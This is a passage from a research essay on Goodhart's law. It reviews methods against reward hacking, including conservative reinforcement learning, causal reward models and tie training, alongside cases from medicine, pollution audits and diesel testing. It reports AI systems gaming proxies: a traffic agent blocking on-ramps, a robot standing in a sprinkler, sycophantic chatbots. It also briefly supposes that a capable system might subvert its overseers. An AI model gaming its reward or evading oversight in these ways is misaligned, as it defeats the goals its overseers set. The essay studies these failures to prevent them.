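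Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers should limit how far the states a policy reaches can differ from those a reference policy reaches. In one of their tasks, the system gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward depends on the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step, so that its actions look almost the same, and still leave patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A limit on states helps prevent this because the reference policy's patients rarely have such levels.

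Following the same idea, they define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward, with correlation r, over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below what the reference policy achieves. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as cars behave as human drivers do. A system trained to maximise average speed had its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

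They also replaced the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence (χ²), and quantilisation shows why that matters. Both start from the ratio between how often the new policy does something and how often the reference policy does it. KL averages the logarithm of this ratio, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. A quantiliser that picks from the top 10% of options makes those options 10 times as likely, so KL is 2.3 and χ² is 9. Picking from the top 1% raises KL to 4.6 and χ² to 99. The worst-case overestimate grows tenfold between these two cases, but a KL penalty only doubles.

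Laidlaw and colleagues prove that limiting χ² protects the true reward. Measure each reward's gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 if χ² is 1 and at least 0.19 if χ² is 2. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so it no longer rules out a loss. There is also a proof that almost no limit on actions alone can give such a guarantee.

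The experiments tested the idea on five tasks, with five training runs for each setting. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Proxy with no limit | Reference policy | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
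| Glucose control (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

A chatbot that gives a single reply never reaches a later state, so for that task limiting states is the same as limiting actions, and the small difference comes from using χ² instead of KL. In the other tasks, limiting states worked better than limiting only actions, most clearly in glucose control, where limiting actions did not improve on the reference policy even at the best setting of the limit.

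The last column gives a rough idea of how much improvement is lost by staying close to the reference policy. In traffic control, the system with the χ² limit achieved 84% of the improvement that training on the true reward did, and in glucose control it achieved 86%. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11%. The proxy there leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and the best policies are presumably very different from the reference policy. A variant that used KL to limit only the states reached just 21%. In tomato watering, the system with the limit beat the one trained on the true reward, so training on the true reward does not set a strict upper bound.

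These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. For each kind of limit, the table reports results at the strength that gave the highest true reward, but a designer who could measure true reward that well would have less need for a proxy.

### Preparing for the worst reward

Liu and colleagues' paper, from April 2026, addresses that weakness. Laidlaw's method trains on one proxy with a penalty for distance. Liu and colleagues consider every reward function that has the assumed correlation r with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This robust optimisation problem turns out to have a simple solution, which again amounts to maximising the proxy minus a penalty based on χ². The guarantee becomes:

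gain in true reward ≥ r × gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × (χ² − (gain in proxy)²))

This formula differs by subtracting a term from χ², so it doesn't penalise the distance a policy must move from the reference policy to raise the proxy. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.5 to 0.8. With a χ² of 2 or 4, the two guarantees are almost the same.

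They used the same five tasks and compared their method with Laidlaw's. Under the worst reward consistent with the assumed correlation, their policy scored −268 in traffic control, against −19,600 for Laidlaw's, and −63 in the pandemic task, against −5.3 million. It would be surprising if a method trained for the worst case did not win on the worst case. The results on the actual true reward are mixed:

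| Task | Reference policy | Laidlaw's method | Robust optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomato watering | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

Robust optimisation did worse than Laidlaw's method in traffic control, tomato watering and the chatbot task. It did better in the pandemic task, where Laidlaw's method did worse than the reference policy, a result that counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw's definition.

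The designer also has to choose the assumed correlation, which raises the same problem as setting f. In Liu and colleagues' traffic control results, only 0.3 and 0.4, among settings from 0.1 to 0.8, produced a policy that beat the reference policy. In tomato watering, settings from 0.2 to 0.6 did so, while 0.1 and settings of 0.7 or higher did much worse than the reference policy. They pick the setting with the best worst-case score, which does not require the true reward, and recommend starting with a moderate value.

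The most cautious setting did surprisingly badly. A policy under an extremely strong limit should copy the reference policy, but the policy trained with a correlation of 0.1 scored −1,428 in traffic control, well below the reference policy's −1,004. One possible reason is that the distance is an estimate. Both methods calculate it from the output of a second neural network, called a discriminator, which is trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu and colleagues found that Laidlaw's discriminator had too little training, so the policy could drift into states that the reference policy never visits without incurring the full penalty. Training the discriminator longer halved the time spent in such states in traffic control, but the true reward also fell, from −666 to −799.

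### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, also from April 2026, uses uncertainty as the sign that a case is unfamiliar. The system keeps five separate estimates of each action's value, and three simulated human annotators rate the same actions. It divides the average value by a number that grows with both kinds of disagreement:

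score = average value / (1 + λ × (½ × disagreement among estimates + ½ × disagreement among annotators))

Singha mostly used λ = 2. At that setting, an action worth 4 with a disagreement of 1 from each source scores 1.33. An action worth 3 with a disagreement of 0.1 from each scores 2.5, so the system ranks the second action higher.

The main test was a grid in which the agent should reach a goal worth 10 points. Trap squares on the way give 4 points each time the agent visits them, although they are bad for the true objective. On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, an agent trained with DQN, a standard learning method, visited the traps 4,289.5 times on average over the last 100 episodes. Singha's agent visited them 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. Conservative Q-learning did not help, with 4,366.6 visits, probably because it penalises unfamiliar actions and the traps were very familiar by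 then.

There are good reasons to doubt the headline figure. Singha gave one of the simulated annotators much noisier ratings on trap squares than elsewhere, so disagreement among the annotators partly reveals where the traps are. The trap count for the same grid is also 274 in one table and 10 in another.

The agent's caution also seems to have greatly lowered its score. It learned to avoid the traps, but apparently not to reach the goal. On the 6 × 6 grid its true return settled at about −4.0. An agent loses 0.1 points per step and an episode ends after 40 steps, so −4.0 is what it would score by wandering until time runs out. On the 10 × 10 grid its average reward was 1.23, although walking straight to the goal would have earned about 8.

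Singha's formula, which divides a value by 1 plus its uncertainty, is also hard to place among the four matched remedies because it is very close to the shrinkage formula. The main difference is that it pulls a value towards zero instead of towards a group average. Singha justifies it partly by analogy with a classic method for removing noise from a signal, which keeps the share of the measurement that is signal. Nearly the same arithmetic is therefore used against both regressional and extremal failure.

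### Is conservatism just optimising less?

For a single choice, quantilising is nearly equivalent to considering fewer options. Suppose a decision-maker draws n options from the trusted distribution and takes the one with the highest proxy score. No option is more than n times as likely to be chosen as it was in a single draw, so the expected overestimate is at most n × c, where c is the expected overestimate for a single draw. With c = 0.01, the limit is 0.1 for ten options and 1.0 for a hundred, the same as for quantilising at 10% and 1%. Quantilising does slightly better on the proxy at the same level of risk. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a random pick from the top 10% averages 0.95, while the best of ten options averages 0.91. But a decision-maker could get almost all of the benefit by looking at fewer options, without knowing about extremal failure.

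For a long series of actions, the choice of distance matters as well as the strength of the limit. In glucose control, the usual way to optimise less is to strengthen the limit on actions, but no strength that Laidlaw and colleagues tried produced a policy better than the reference. Limiting states allowed much more improvement because it restricted where the policy could go, rather than just how much it could change at each step. However, they didn't include runs that simply stopped training sooner, so their comparison doesn't settle whether the state limit works better than early stopping.

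Conservatism also works on failures that don't look extremal. In the tomato-watering task, the proxy gives the robot extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. Standing there doesn't water them, so this is a causal failure. The on-ramp blockade is similar. The χ² limit raised the true reward in tomato watering from 2.35 to 9.17 without anyone having to classify the failure. It worked because the reference policy rarely does these things. It would presumably help much less against a trick that the reference policy often uses. If earlier recruits to a basketball club lied about their height as often as today's applicants do, choosing applicants who resemble those recruits won't keep the liars out.

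Conservatism is clearly the wrong choice for regressional failure. If we remove the circle from the bell curve with a correlation of 0.8 and draw a million options, the option with the highest proxy score has an average G of 3.9, while a random pick from the top 1% averages 2.1. A decision-maker who wrongly fears a boundary therefore gives up almost half of the G available to her. Wrongly assuming that there is no boundary is worse, because a decision-maker who searches far enough ends up with nothing.

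This gives the categories some use, since it matters a great deal whether noise is the only problem. But that only requires separating regressional failure from everything else, and the label "extremal" adds little. A team can learn more by sampling the reference policy's outputs to see whether the policy is already good and whether it ever produces the behaviour that worries them. They can do this without classifying the failure.

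## Does causal modelling help when the measure moves but the goal does not?

Conservatism kept the tomato-watering robot out of the sprinkler only because the reference policy rarely stood there. A designer with a correct causal model would know that standing in the sprinkler changes what the robot sees but does nothing for the tomatoes, so she could rule it out in advance, whatever the reference policy did. Getting a correct model is the hard part, and medicine has good records of what happened when people acted on a wrong one.

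### Three interventions

Manheim and Garrabrant draw causal diagrams in which an arrow from X to the goal means that changing X changes the goal. The three causal failures they describe differ in where the decision-maker intervenes.

In a shared-cause intervention, the diagram is metric ← X → goal. Suppose a school gives two exams, and each score is a pupil's general exam skill plus independent noise with the same variance as the skill. The scores have a correlation of 0.5. If a teacher trains every pupil to the same high level of skill, both averages rise but the correlation falls to zero, because only the noise still varies. Someone who knew the diagram would go ahead with the training, since it raises both scores, but would stop using one exam to predict the other.

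In an intermediary intervention, the diagram is goal → X → metric. Suppose a school wants its pupils to understand history. Understanding produces well-organised essays, and examiners reward organisation, which is X here. If the school hands out an essay template, marks rise but understanding doesn't. Someone with the right diagram would teach more history instead. If the arrows ran from the metric through X to the goal, changing X would improve the goal, so the direction of the arrows matters as much as the list of variables.

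In the third case, metric manipulation, the decision-maker sets the metric directly and changes nothing else, as when a teacher rewrites grades. The right advice is to leave the metric alone and ignore any altered score. The causal diagram is the same when a pupil breaks into the gradebook, but keeping him out is a security problem.

Manheim and Garrabrant also describe causal mistakes that do not lead to causal failure. Suppose a basketball club believes that height causes skill, when years at a sports academy explain both. If the club recruits only players with ten years at an academy, height no longer helps predict skill. The club has the wrong causal model, but it has only selected players, not changed them, so this case resembles extremal failure. Overlooking an intermediary usually just adds noise, which worsens regressional failure. A better causal model would therefore help with other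 kinds of failure too.

Garrabrant advises inferring the causal structure before intervening, but his co-author Manheim (2018) argued in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that this is hard to do. He argued that even randomised trials do not reveal causal structure well unless they test every combination of factors, and ten on/off factors already make 1,024 combinations. His example of a mistaken causal model is a government that kills crop-eating birds without considering that the birds also eat other pests. In his view, telling an AI system to keep its impact small does not solve this, because the system predicts its impact from the same mistaken model.

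One commenter on his post suggested a more modest use of causal models, in which an AI system explains how its plan affects the proxy and a person looks for steps that bypass the goal. For example, if the goal is happiness and the proxy is an online questionnaire, the person can reject a plan that involves hacking the questionnaire without understanding how the hack works. Manheim replied that people often don't understand the domain well enough for this. His reply seems right for the birds but not for the questionnaire, where a very crude diagram is enough.

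### Drugs that improved the measure

Doctors often judge a drug by a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For example, heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs saved lives. Its investigators first gave the drugs to patients openly, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats were suppressed to keep taking a drug or to take a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reports on the 1,498 patients in the comparison of encainide and flecainide with placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743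 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs suppress, accounted for 43 deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

The second case is HDL cholesterol, often called good cholesterol. People with more of it have fewer heart attacks, and torcetrapib raises it by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter et al., 2007) reported a trial of 15,067 patients who all took a statin. Half of them, chosen at random, also took torcetrapib. After a year, their HDL cholesterol had risen by 72.1% and their LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, had fallen by 24.9%. But their rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher than in the group taking only the statin, and 93 of them died, compared with 59 in the other group.

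Researchers learned of both errors from randomised trials that measured the goal. Causal reasoning had been part of the problem. Doctors suppressed extra heartbeats because they had a plausible causal model in which extra beats trigger fatal rhythms. A sceptic might have proposed a different model, in which scarred heart muscle causes both the extra beats and the deaths. She would have expected the drugs to do no good, but not to more than double the death rate.

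None of the three diagrams covers this harm, because none has a direct arrow from the intervention to the goal. Encainide and flecainide can themselves cause dangerous rhythms in a damaged heart. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. A team that modelled only the relation between cholesterol and heart attacks, however carefully, would have left out these harmful effects.

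### What genes could have predicted

Mendelian randomisation is a way to test a causal claim without giving anyone a drug. Parents each pass on one of their two copies of a gene at random, so people who inherit a variant that raises HDL cholesterol should resemble other people in diet, income and most other respects. If HDL protects the heart, they should have fewer heart attacks.

In *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, Voight and colleagues (2012) studied such a variant in 20,913 people who had had heart attacks and 95,407 who had not. Carriers had more HDL cholesterol, by an amount associated with a 13% lower risk in observational data, but their odds of a heart attack were almost the same as non-carriers' (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11). The same method can detect a real cause, since genes that raised LDL cholesterol by one standard deviation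 roughly doubled the odds.

This evidence was excellent, but it came more than five years after Pfizer stopped the torcetrapib trial. With it, researchers could have predicted that the rise in HDL would not help, but not that patients would die. The fall in LDL would have led them to expect some benefit. Sofat and colleagues (2010) compared the effects of torcetrapib with those of natural variants of the CETP gene and found that the variants changed cholesterol in the same way but did not raise blood pressure. The rise in blood pressure was therefore specific to the torcetrapib molecule, and no study of the gene could have revealed it.

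Dalcetrapib, another drug that blocks CETP, was a cleaner test of the HDL theory because it barely changes LDL. In a trial of 15,871 patients, reported in 2012, HDL rose by 31% to 40%, but the rate of cardiovascular events did not improve.

Mendelian randomisation is partly causal modelling and partly a test by intervention. It relies on the causal assumption that the genetic variant affects the heart only through HDL. But the evidence comes from a change that people inherit at random, rather than from a causal diagram fitted to data from ordinary patients.

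### Why reward models like long answers

Human raters tend to prefer longer answers, partly because thorough answers are usually long. A reward model trained on their choices learns to score longer answers higher. A chatbot trained against that reward model can then raise its score by padding, which is metric manipulation, or close to it. Researchers call this length bias. It is a spurious correlation, meaning that length goes with good answers in the training data but doesn't make an answer good.

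More data of the same kind does not solve this. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) worked out why for a simple model that scores an answer as a weighted sum of its features. The model is trained directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. When score differences are small, the weights after unlimited training solve a pair of linear equations.

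Suppose the features are accuracy, which is what matters, and length, which is not. On average the preferred answer beats the rejected one by 0.5 units on each. The average squared gap between the two answers is 1 for each feature, and the average product of the two gaps is 0.5, since accurate answers are often long. In suitable units, the equations are:

accuracy weight + 0.5 × length weight = 0.5

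0.5 × accuracy weight + length weight = 0.5

The model gives length and accuracy the same weight, 0.33. Adding more pairs would only make the estimates of these weights more precise.

Moya and colleagues trace the weight on length to two sources, the average length advantage of the preferred answers and the correlation between length and accuracy. These can cancel. If the preferred answers had a length advantage of only 0.25 units, the weight on length would be exactly zero. One would expect that same advantage if raters cared only about accuracy and longer answers tended to be more accurate. So the model in this example gives length a positive weight because raters like length for its own sake, or because length tracks some quality that the model has no feature for.

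Moya and colleagues propose tie training as a remedy. A designer collects pairs of equally good answers, labels one of each pair as preferred by tossing a coin, and adds the pairs to the data. Because the labels are random, the ties favour neither long nor short answers. But they penalise any weight on length, because a model that confidently prefers the longer of two equal answers is wrong half the time. In the equations, adding three ties for every ordinary pair, each with a length gap of one unit, changes the coefficient of the length weight in the second line from 1 to 4.

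The table compares this with simply removing the average length advantage from the data.

| Training data | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Average length advantage reduced to zero | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Three ties added per ordinary pair | 0.47 | 0.07 |

Removing the length advantage overcorrects, and the model now prefers short answers. The designer should have reduced the advantage to 0.25, but she could know that only if she knew how length and accuracy are related. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) proposes cancelling the average advantage by labelling ties in the opposite direction, and acknowledges the same weakness, because this does not remove the effect of the correlation between length and accuracy. With tie training, she does not need to know the 0.25 figure.

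Moya and colleagues tested tie training on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model that had to choose between two hotels for a user (described in the post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*). In training, good features such as a hotel's rating were correlated with irrelevant ones such as its street number. They then tested the models with that correlation removed or reversed. The model with tie training did much better than the one with ordinary training, which did poorly.

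### Building invariance into the reward model

Tie training changes the data, whereas the method in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) changes the training objective. The designer names a spurious factor, such as length, and sorts the answers into bins by it. Training then penalises the reward model for treating the bins differently on average. The unconditional version applies this penalty to all answers together, and the conditional version applies it separately to the preferred and rejected answers.

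Their most striking result concerns sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. They trained Llama-3 8B on data in which the preferred answer began "Yes, you are right." 80% of the time. They then sampled 50 answers to each test question and measured the share of questions for which every answer was sycophantic. It was 92.67% with an ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional version and 19.78% with the conditional version. This is a large effect, though the experimenters had planted the bias themselves and knew exactly which bias to specify.

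They also tested the method on length bias. The causal versions won more comparisons than an ordinary reward model with a penalty on length, but the results appear only as plots of many runs.

The conditional version was not always better. On IMDB film reviews, where the planted bias linked positive reviews to concepts such as music or comedy, average accuracy on reviews without the concept was 74.4% for the ordinary reward model, 87.9% for the unconditional version and about 61% for the conditional version. The unconditional version was also better in the tests of demographic discrimination. Someone who correctly diagnosed all of these as causal failures would still have had to try both versions to find out which worked.

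No version is safe everywhere because the penalty only makes the reward statistically independent of length. Any reward model that truly ignores length must meet this condition, but a model can meet it and still be wrong. If long answers really are more accurate on average, equalizing average rewards across lengths penalizes some of that accuracy.

### Naming the causes instead

The main objection to causal reward models is that they remove only the misleading features that the designer already knows about. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, adjusts neurons inside a reward model to counter five types of bias, all chosen in advance.

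Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to avoid this by naming only the causes of quality. In their method, Crome, a language model lists what makes an answer to a given question good, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites answers so that one of these gets better or worse while the rest stays as similar as possible. The reward model learns from these pairs to respond to each cause. The pairs are counterfactual data because each shows what the same answer would have looked like if one thing had been different.

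Crome also trains the reward model to ignore differences such as length or polish by attaching pairs of answers to an unrelated question. Two answers about photosynthesis are equally useless as replies to a question about tax, so the reward model learns to score them as a tie.

On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, Crome scored 87.84% with a Gemma-2 9B base model, against 81.22% for ordinary training and 82.54% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. The gain was largest on safety questions, where Crome scored 87.14% against 77.48% for ordinary training. With other base models, Crome sometimes did worse than RRM on chat questions. Training on only the rewritten answers, without ties, did worse than every version with ties. On a second test, which rewords answers without changing their meaning, Crome's accuracy fell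 by 19.78% relative to RewardBench and RRM's by 21.54%, so both remained quite sensitive to surface features.

Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of misleading features, so a designer could have thousands of unnamed ones and still learn the right weights. The proof assumes that changing a cause of quality never changes a misleading feature. Length is an exception because a clearer or more complete answer often has a different length, as they acknowledge when they explain why they need the ties.

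Crome requires a list of the qualities that make an answer good, rather than a list of the features that could mislead the reward model. The first list seems easier to write, but a language model writes it, and an omission from either list does harm. If humour makes some answers better but is not on the list, Crome does not help the reward model distinguish humour from polish.

Other work searches for misleading features. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that looks for surface patterns that predict human preferences. Without being told what to look for, it found several known biases, including length, formatting and apologetic refusals. But on one of the benchmark's six sets of questions, none of its 95 candidate patterns was significant, and the search cannot show whether there was no bias or the program could not express it. The program also found that length predicted preference in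 a set of supposedly tied answers, which could be a problem for anyone who plans to train on existing ties.

Tie training is also a partial answer to the objection. It reduces the weight on any misleading feature that differs between the tied answers, whether or not anyone has named it, but not on features that never differ. The post on tie training points out that some correlations hold throughout training and break later. A system that wants to appear successful will usually do so by being helpful, until it becomes capable enough to subvert its overseers. Ties would help here only if the designer could include some between answers that are equally helpful but differ in how successful they appear.

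### When the bias moves elsewhere

There is a worse possibility than missing a feature. Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model with a penalty on length, using four runs for each strength of the penalty. They compared no penalty with the strongest one:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
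|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, an open-ended quiz | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and quiz accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage. Under pressure to be brief, the model probably dropped its caveats because hedging takes words and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. Lamparth and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and they used only one policy, one reward model and one dataset.

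A more sophisticated fix can also improve the measure without achieving the goal. In a re-test, a published method that estimates how reward depends on length and subtracts the effect cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all questions pooled together. But a chatbot chooses among answers to the same question, and among those the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Another method, which removes the direction that represents length inside the reward model, did better and improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models.

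They also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful fix from one that moved the bias or overcorrected, even if the test includes the true reward of every answer. This is because training leads the chatbot to give answers outside the test set, and which answers it gives depends on where it started. None of the 30 published fixes they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias instead of moving it.

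They recommend optimising against the corrected reward model, at least briefly, and then measuring the resulting answers. They would check accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy, using at least two starting models. These checks show only that the bias has not moved to one of the listed features. The CAST investigators did something similar when they intervened and then counted deaths as well as heartbeats.

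### Which variable to model

A decision-maker can learn from the causal label that she shouldn't trust a correlation from passive data once she starts changing things, but she can't learn which variable to model. A cardiologist who knew that suppressing irregular heartbeats might be a causal failure would have had at least two plausible causal diagrams, and neither included the effect that killed patients. She would have needed an experiment to choose between them, because causal failure can look like ordinary noise in patients' records.

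A causal model still helps decide which experiment to run. Deaths are slow and expensive to count, and the torcetrapib trial needed 15,067 patients. Genetic evidence that HDL does not protect the heart would have been a strong reason to test something else first. In the reward models, a rough causal idea (equally good answers should get equal scores) was enough to design the ties, which worked more reliably than any attempt to calculate the exact effect of length.

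Some generic methods do as well without a causal model. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single reward score with three, each on its own scale, so that a chatbot gains less by excelling on only one. When training concentrates on one score, a monitor reduces that score's weight and tightens the limit on how far the chatbot may change. Nobody has to identify length as the problem first. Their chatbot won 56.51% of comparisons against a GPT-4 model when the judge's scores were adjusted for length, compared with 41.92% for one trained on a single score, and its answers were about 15% shorter. The judge was another language model, so the win rate is also a proxy. The method combines a better proxy with less optimisation, and a team could have tried both without deciding that length bias is a causal failure.

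## Does security engineering stop people and AI systems gaming a measure?

In an adversarial failure, someone gains when the measure goes wrong and may look for a new way around each fix, whereas nobody in the heart-drug trials was trying to defeat the measure.

### Where the opponent's aims come from

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial failure into two cases. In the first, which they call adversarial misalignment, the other agent already has its own aims. In the second, the decision-maker creates the agent's aim by offering an incentive.

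Their model of the first case shows how an agent can profit without altering the measure. Suppose a city scores bids for building contracts, and each score is the bid's true quality plus an error that a contractor can predict, perhaps because the city overrates glossy drawings. The error is +1 or −1, the contractor's profit is +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The contractor submits only the bids for which profit times error equals 1. These are the profitable bids that the city will overrate and the loss-making bids that it will underrate, so their average profit is zero. But if the bids are equally good, the city picks the overrated ones, all of which are profitable. If the contractor had submitted all her bids, only half of the city's picks would have been profitable. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this case with Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's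 observation that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more others corrupt it.

They name the second case after a story about colonial India, in which the British authorities supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, and soon there were more cobras than before. In causal terms, breeding added a cause of dead cobras that did not exist when the authorities chose the measure.

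The two cases need different fixes. The authorities could end the breeding by cancelling the reward, because the breeders bred cobras only to collect it. The contractor wants her profit no matter how the city scores the bids, so the city has to detect her gaming or exclude her from bidding.

### What security engineering supplies

Security engineers begin by stating who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. They then try to keep the people being tested away from the test's controls, check at unpredictable times, compare a sample of the results with an independent measurement, and penalize cheating. None of these methods has a formula like the one for shrinkage.

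Garrabrant's suggestion in *Goodhart Taxonomy* to keep the proxy secret fits badly with security engineering. Under a rule of cryptography dating back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in the nineteenth century, a system should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An employer who keeps the basis for promotions secret has no such key. Staff can work out the measure by watching who gets promoted, and the employer then needs a whole new one. A secret measure also gives honest people no guidance, since a factory can't keep to a pollution limit it doesn't know.

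A random check comes much closer to the rule. The inspector can announce that she will re-measure 20% of all readings and keep secret only which ones, replacing that secret with each new draw. If she draws each reading independently, a cheat who fakes three readings has a 51% chance of having none of them checked, and one who fakes ten has an 11% chance. The penalty still has to be large enough. If faking a reading saves 1,000 rupees and the chance of a check is 20%, a cheat who cares only about average gains will keep faking unless the penalty is above 5,000 rupees.

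### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But factories and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, less than it costs to take the pollution readings, so some auditors presumably didn't take them all.

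In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a reform on 473 factories, randomly choosing about half for the new system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. Everyone knew the 20% figure. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely they matched the re-measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

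The colleges also re-measured some factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of factories above the legal limit for airborne dust, while the colleges found 59%. Most of the auditors' figures lay just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. The table gives the share of dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
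| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' re-measurements | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the reform were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the reform, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest auditors. The table shows that some false reporting continued under the reform.

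About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the other group. This difference depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the other group. It falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings are genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator reserves its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, and those factories reduced their pollution most.

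Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but every auditor in the reformed group started receiving it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. A factory could outbid higher pay with a bribe if there were no re-measurement, and an auditor who faced re-measurement but wasn't randomly assigned would still want a reputation for leniency, since lenient auditors get hired again.

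Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software so that neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose who audits whom. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of public policy, puts the fall in emissions in the original trial at 28%.

Both of Manheim and Garrabrant's cases occur here. The factories already wanted to save money on cleaning equipment before any auditor arrived. The auditors had no stake in pollution until the rules made the factories their customers. The reform removed the auditors' reason to lie, but it affected the factories only because the regulator was willing to punish them.

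The same researchers also tested a generic remedy, inspecting factories more often. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the rate of inspection for some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. They estimated that the inspections the regulator chose for itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, because officials inspected the factories they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Random checks make sense for auditors, any of whom might lie about any reading, but less sense when most of the harm comes from a few factories that officials already suspect. The two experiments show that random checks don't suit every adversary, but they don't prove that changing the auditors' incentives works better than extra inspection, because neither raised compliance much.

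### Diesel cars on the road

European diesel cars had to meet a limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are harmful exhaust gases, in a laboratory test. The limits became tighter over the years, but researchers at TU Dresden (2025) point out in a summary of European roadside measurements from 2013 to 2023 that, for a long time, new generations of diesel cars emitted more NOx on the road. Cars that had passed the laboratory test emitted up to four to seven times the permitted amount in ordinary driving.

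The European Commission had been working on a more realistic test since 2007, and since 1 September 2017 new models have had to pass one on the road, with portable equipment measuring the exhaust. The Commission's research centre, the JRC, reports that cars approved this way emit substantially less NOx than earlier ones. TU Dresden's roadside data also show diesel emissions finally meeting the requirements. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2020) found lower NOx from the new diesels in Flanders too, but older diesels remained a concern because the new test doesn't apply to cars already on the road.

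This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat trial because Europe had no comparison group of new models that stayed on the old test. Manufacturers also improved their exhaust treatment over the same period, though probably in large part because their cars had to pass on the road.

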